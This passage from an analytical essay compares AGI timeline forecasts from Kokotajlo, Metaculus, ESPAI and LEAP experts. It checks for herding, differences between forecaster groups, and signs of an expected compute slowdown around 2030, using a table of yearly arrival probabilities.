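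Herding should have a more distinctive effect: forecasts gather around a date after somebody publishes it. *AI 2027* was a good test, because few AI forecasts have had as much publicity. After it appeared in April 2025, its authors' forecasts and Metaculus's both moved later, not towards 2027. A year later, the median forecast among LEAP experts was 2050. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts have converged since 2023, one moving later and the other earlier, but two people learning from the same events would also converge.

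If forecasts depend on who takes part, different groups should give different answers to the same question. The clearest examples are small. In 25 interviews, company researchers took explosive progress more seriously than academics did. ESPAI respondents who had studied in Asia also expected HLMI earlier than other respondents. We can't tell from either example how much of the roughly 17-year gap between Metaculus's date for the first general AI and the LEAP experts' date for AGI comes from who took part.

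If forecasters expect a slowdown around 2030, the chance they give AGI of arriving each year, assuming it hasn't arrived already, should drop around then. We can estimate this chance roughly from the published figures. The probability they assign to each year without that assumption should also peak before the slowdown, but a peak wouldn't be enough to show that they expect one. Even someone who gives AGI the same 3% chance every year until it arrives has a curve that is highest at the start, because AGI is more likely to have arrived already in later years.

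| Forecast | Period | Yearly chance, if not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, expert-level AI (2026) | Until January 2029 | 11% |
| | January 2029 to January 2033 | 15% |
| | January 2033 to January 2037 | 10% |
| ESPAI, HLMI (2023) | 2027 to 2031 | 3% |
| | 2031 to 2047 | 3% |
| | 2047 to 2110 | 1.5% |
| LEAP experts, AGI (2026) | 2026 to 2039 | 1.7% |
| | 2039 to 2050 | 2.6% |
| | 2050 to 2065 | 2.7% |

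Kokotajlo's yearly chance of AGI falls by a third after January 2033, as it should if he expects computing growth to slow. The ESPAI researchers' yearly chance doesn't drop until the middle of the century, and the LEAP experts' rises during the years when Todd would expect it to fall. The LEAP figures are rough because they combine medians from two questions, but only a large error would hide a peak around 2030. The slowdown argument has probably shaped the dates of forecasters who follow computing trends closely, but the surveys and panels that put AGI in the 2040s and later show no sign of it.
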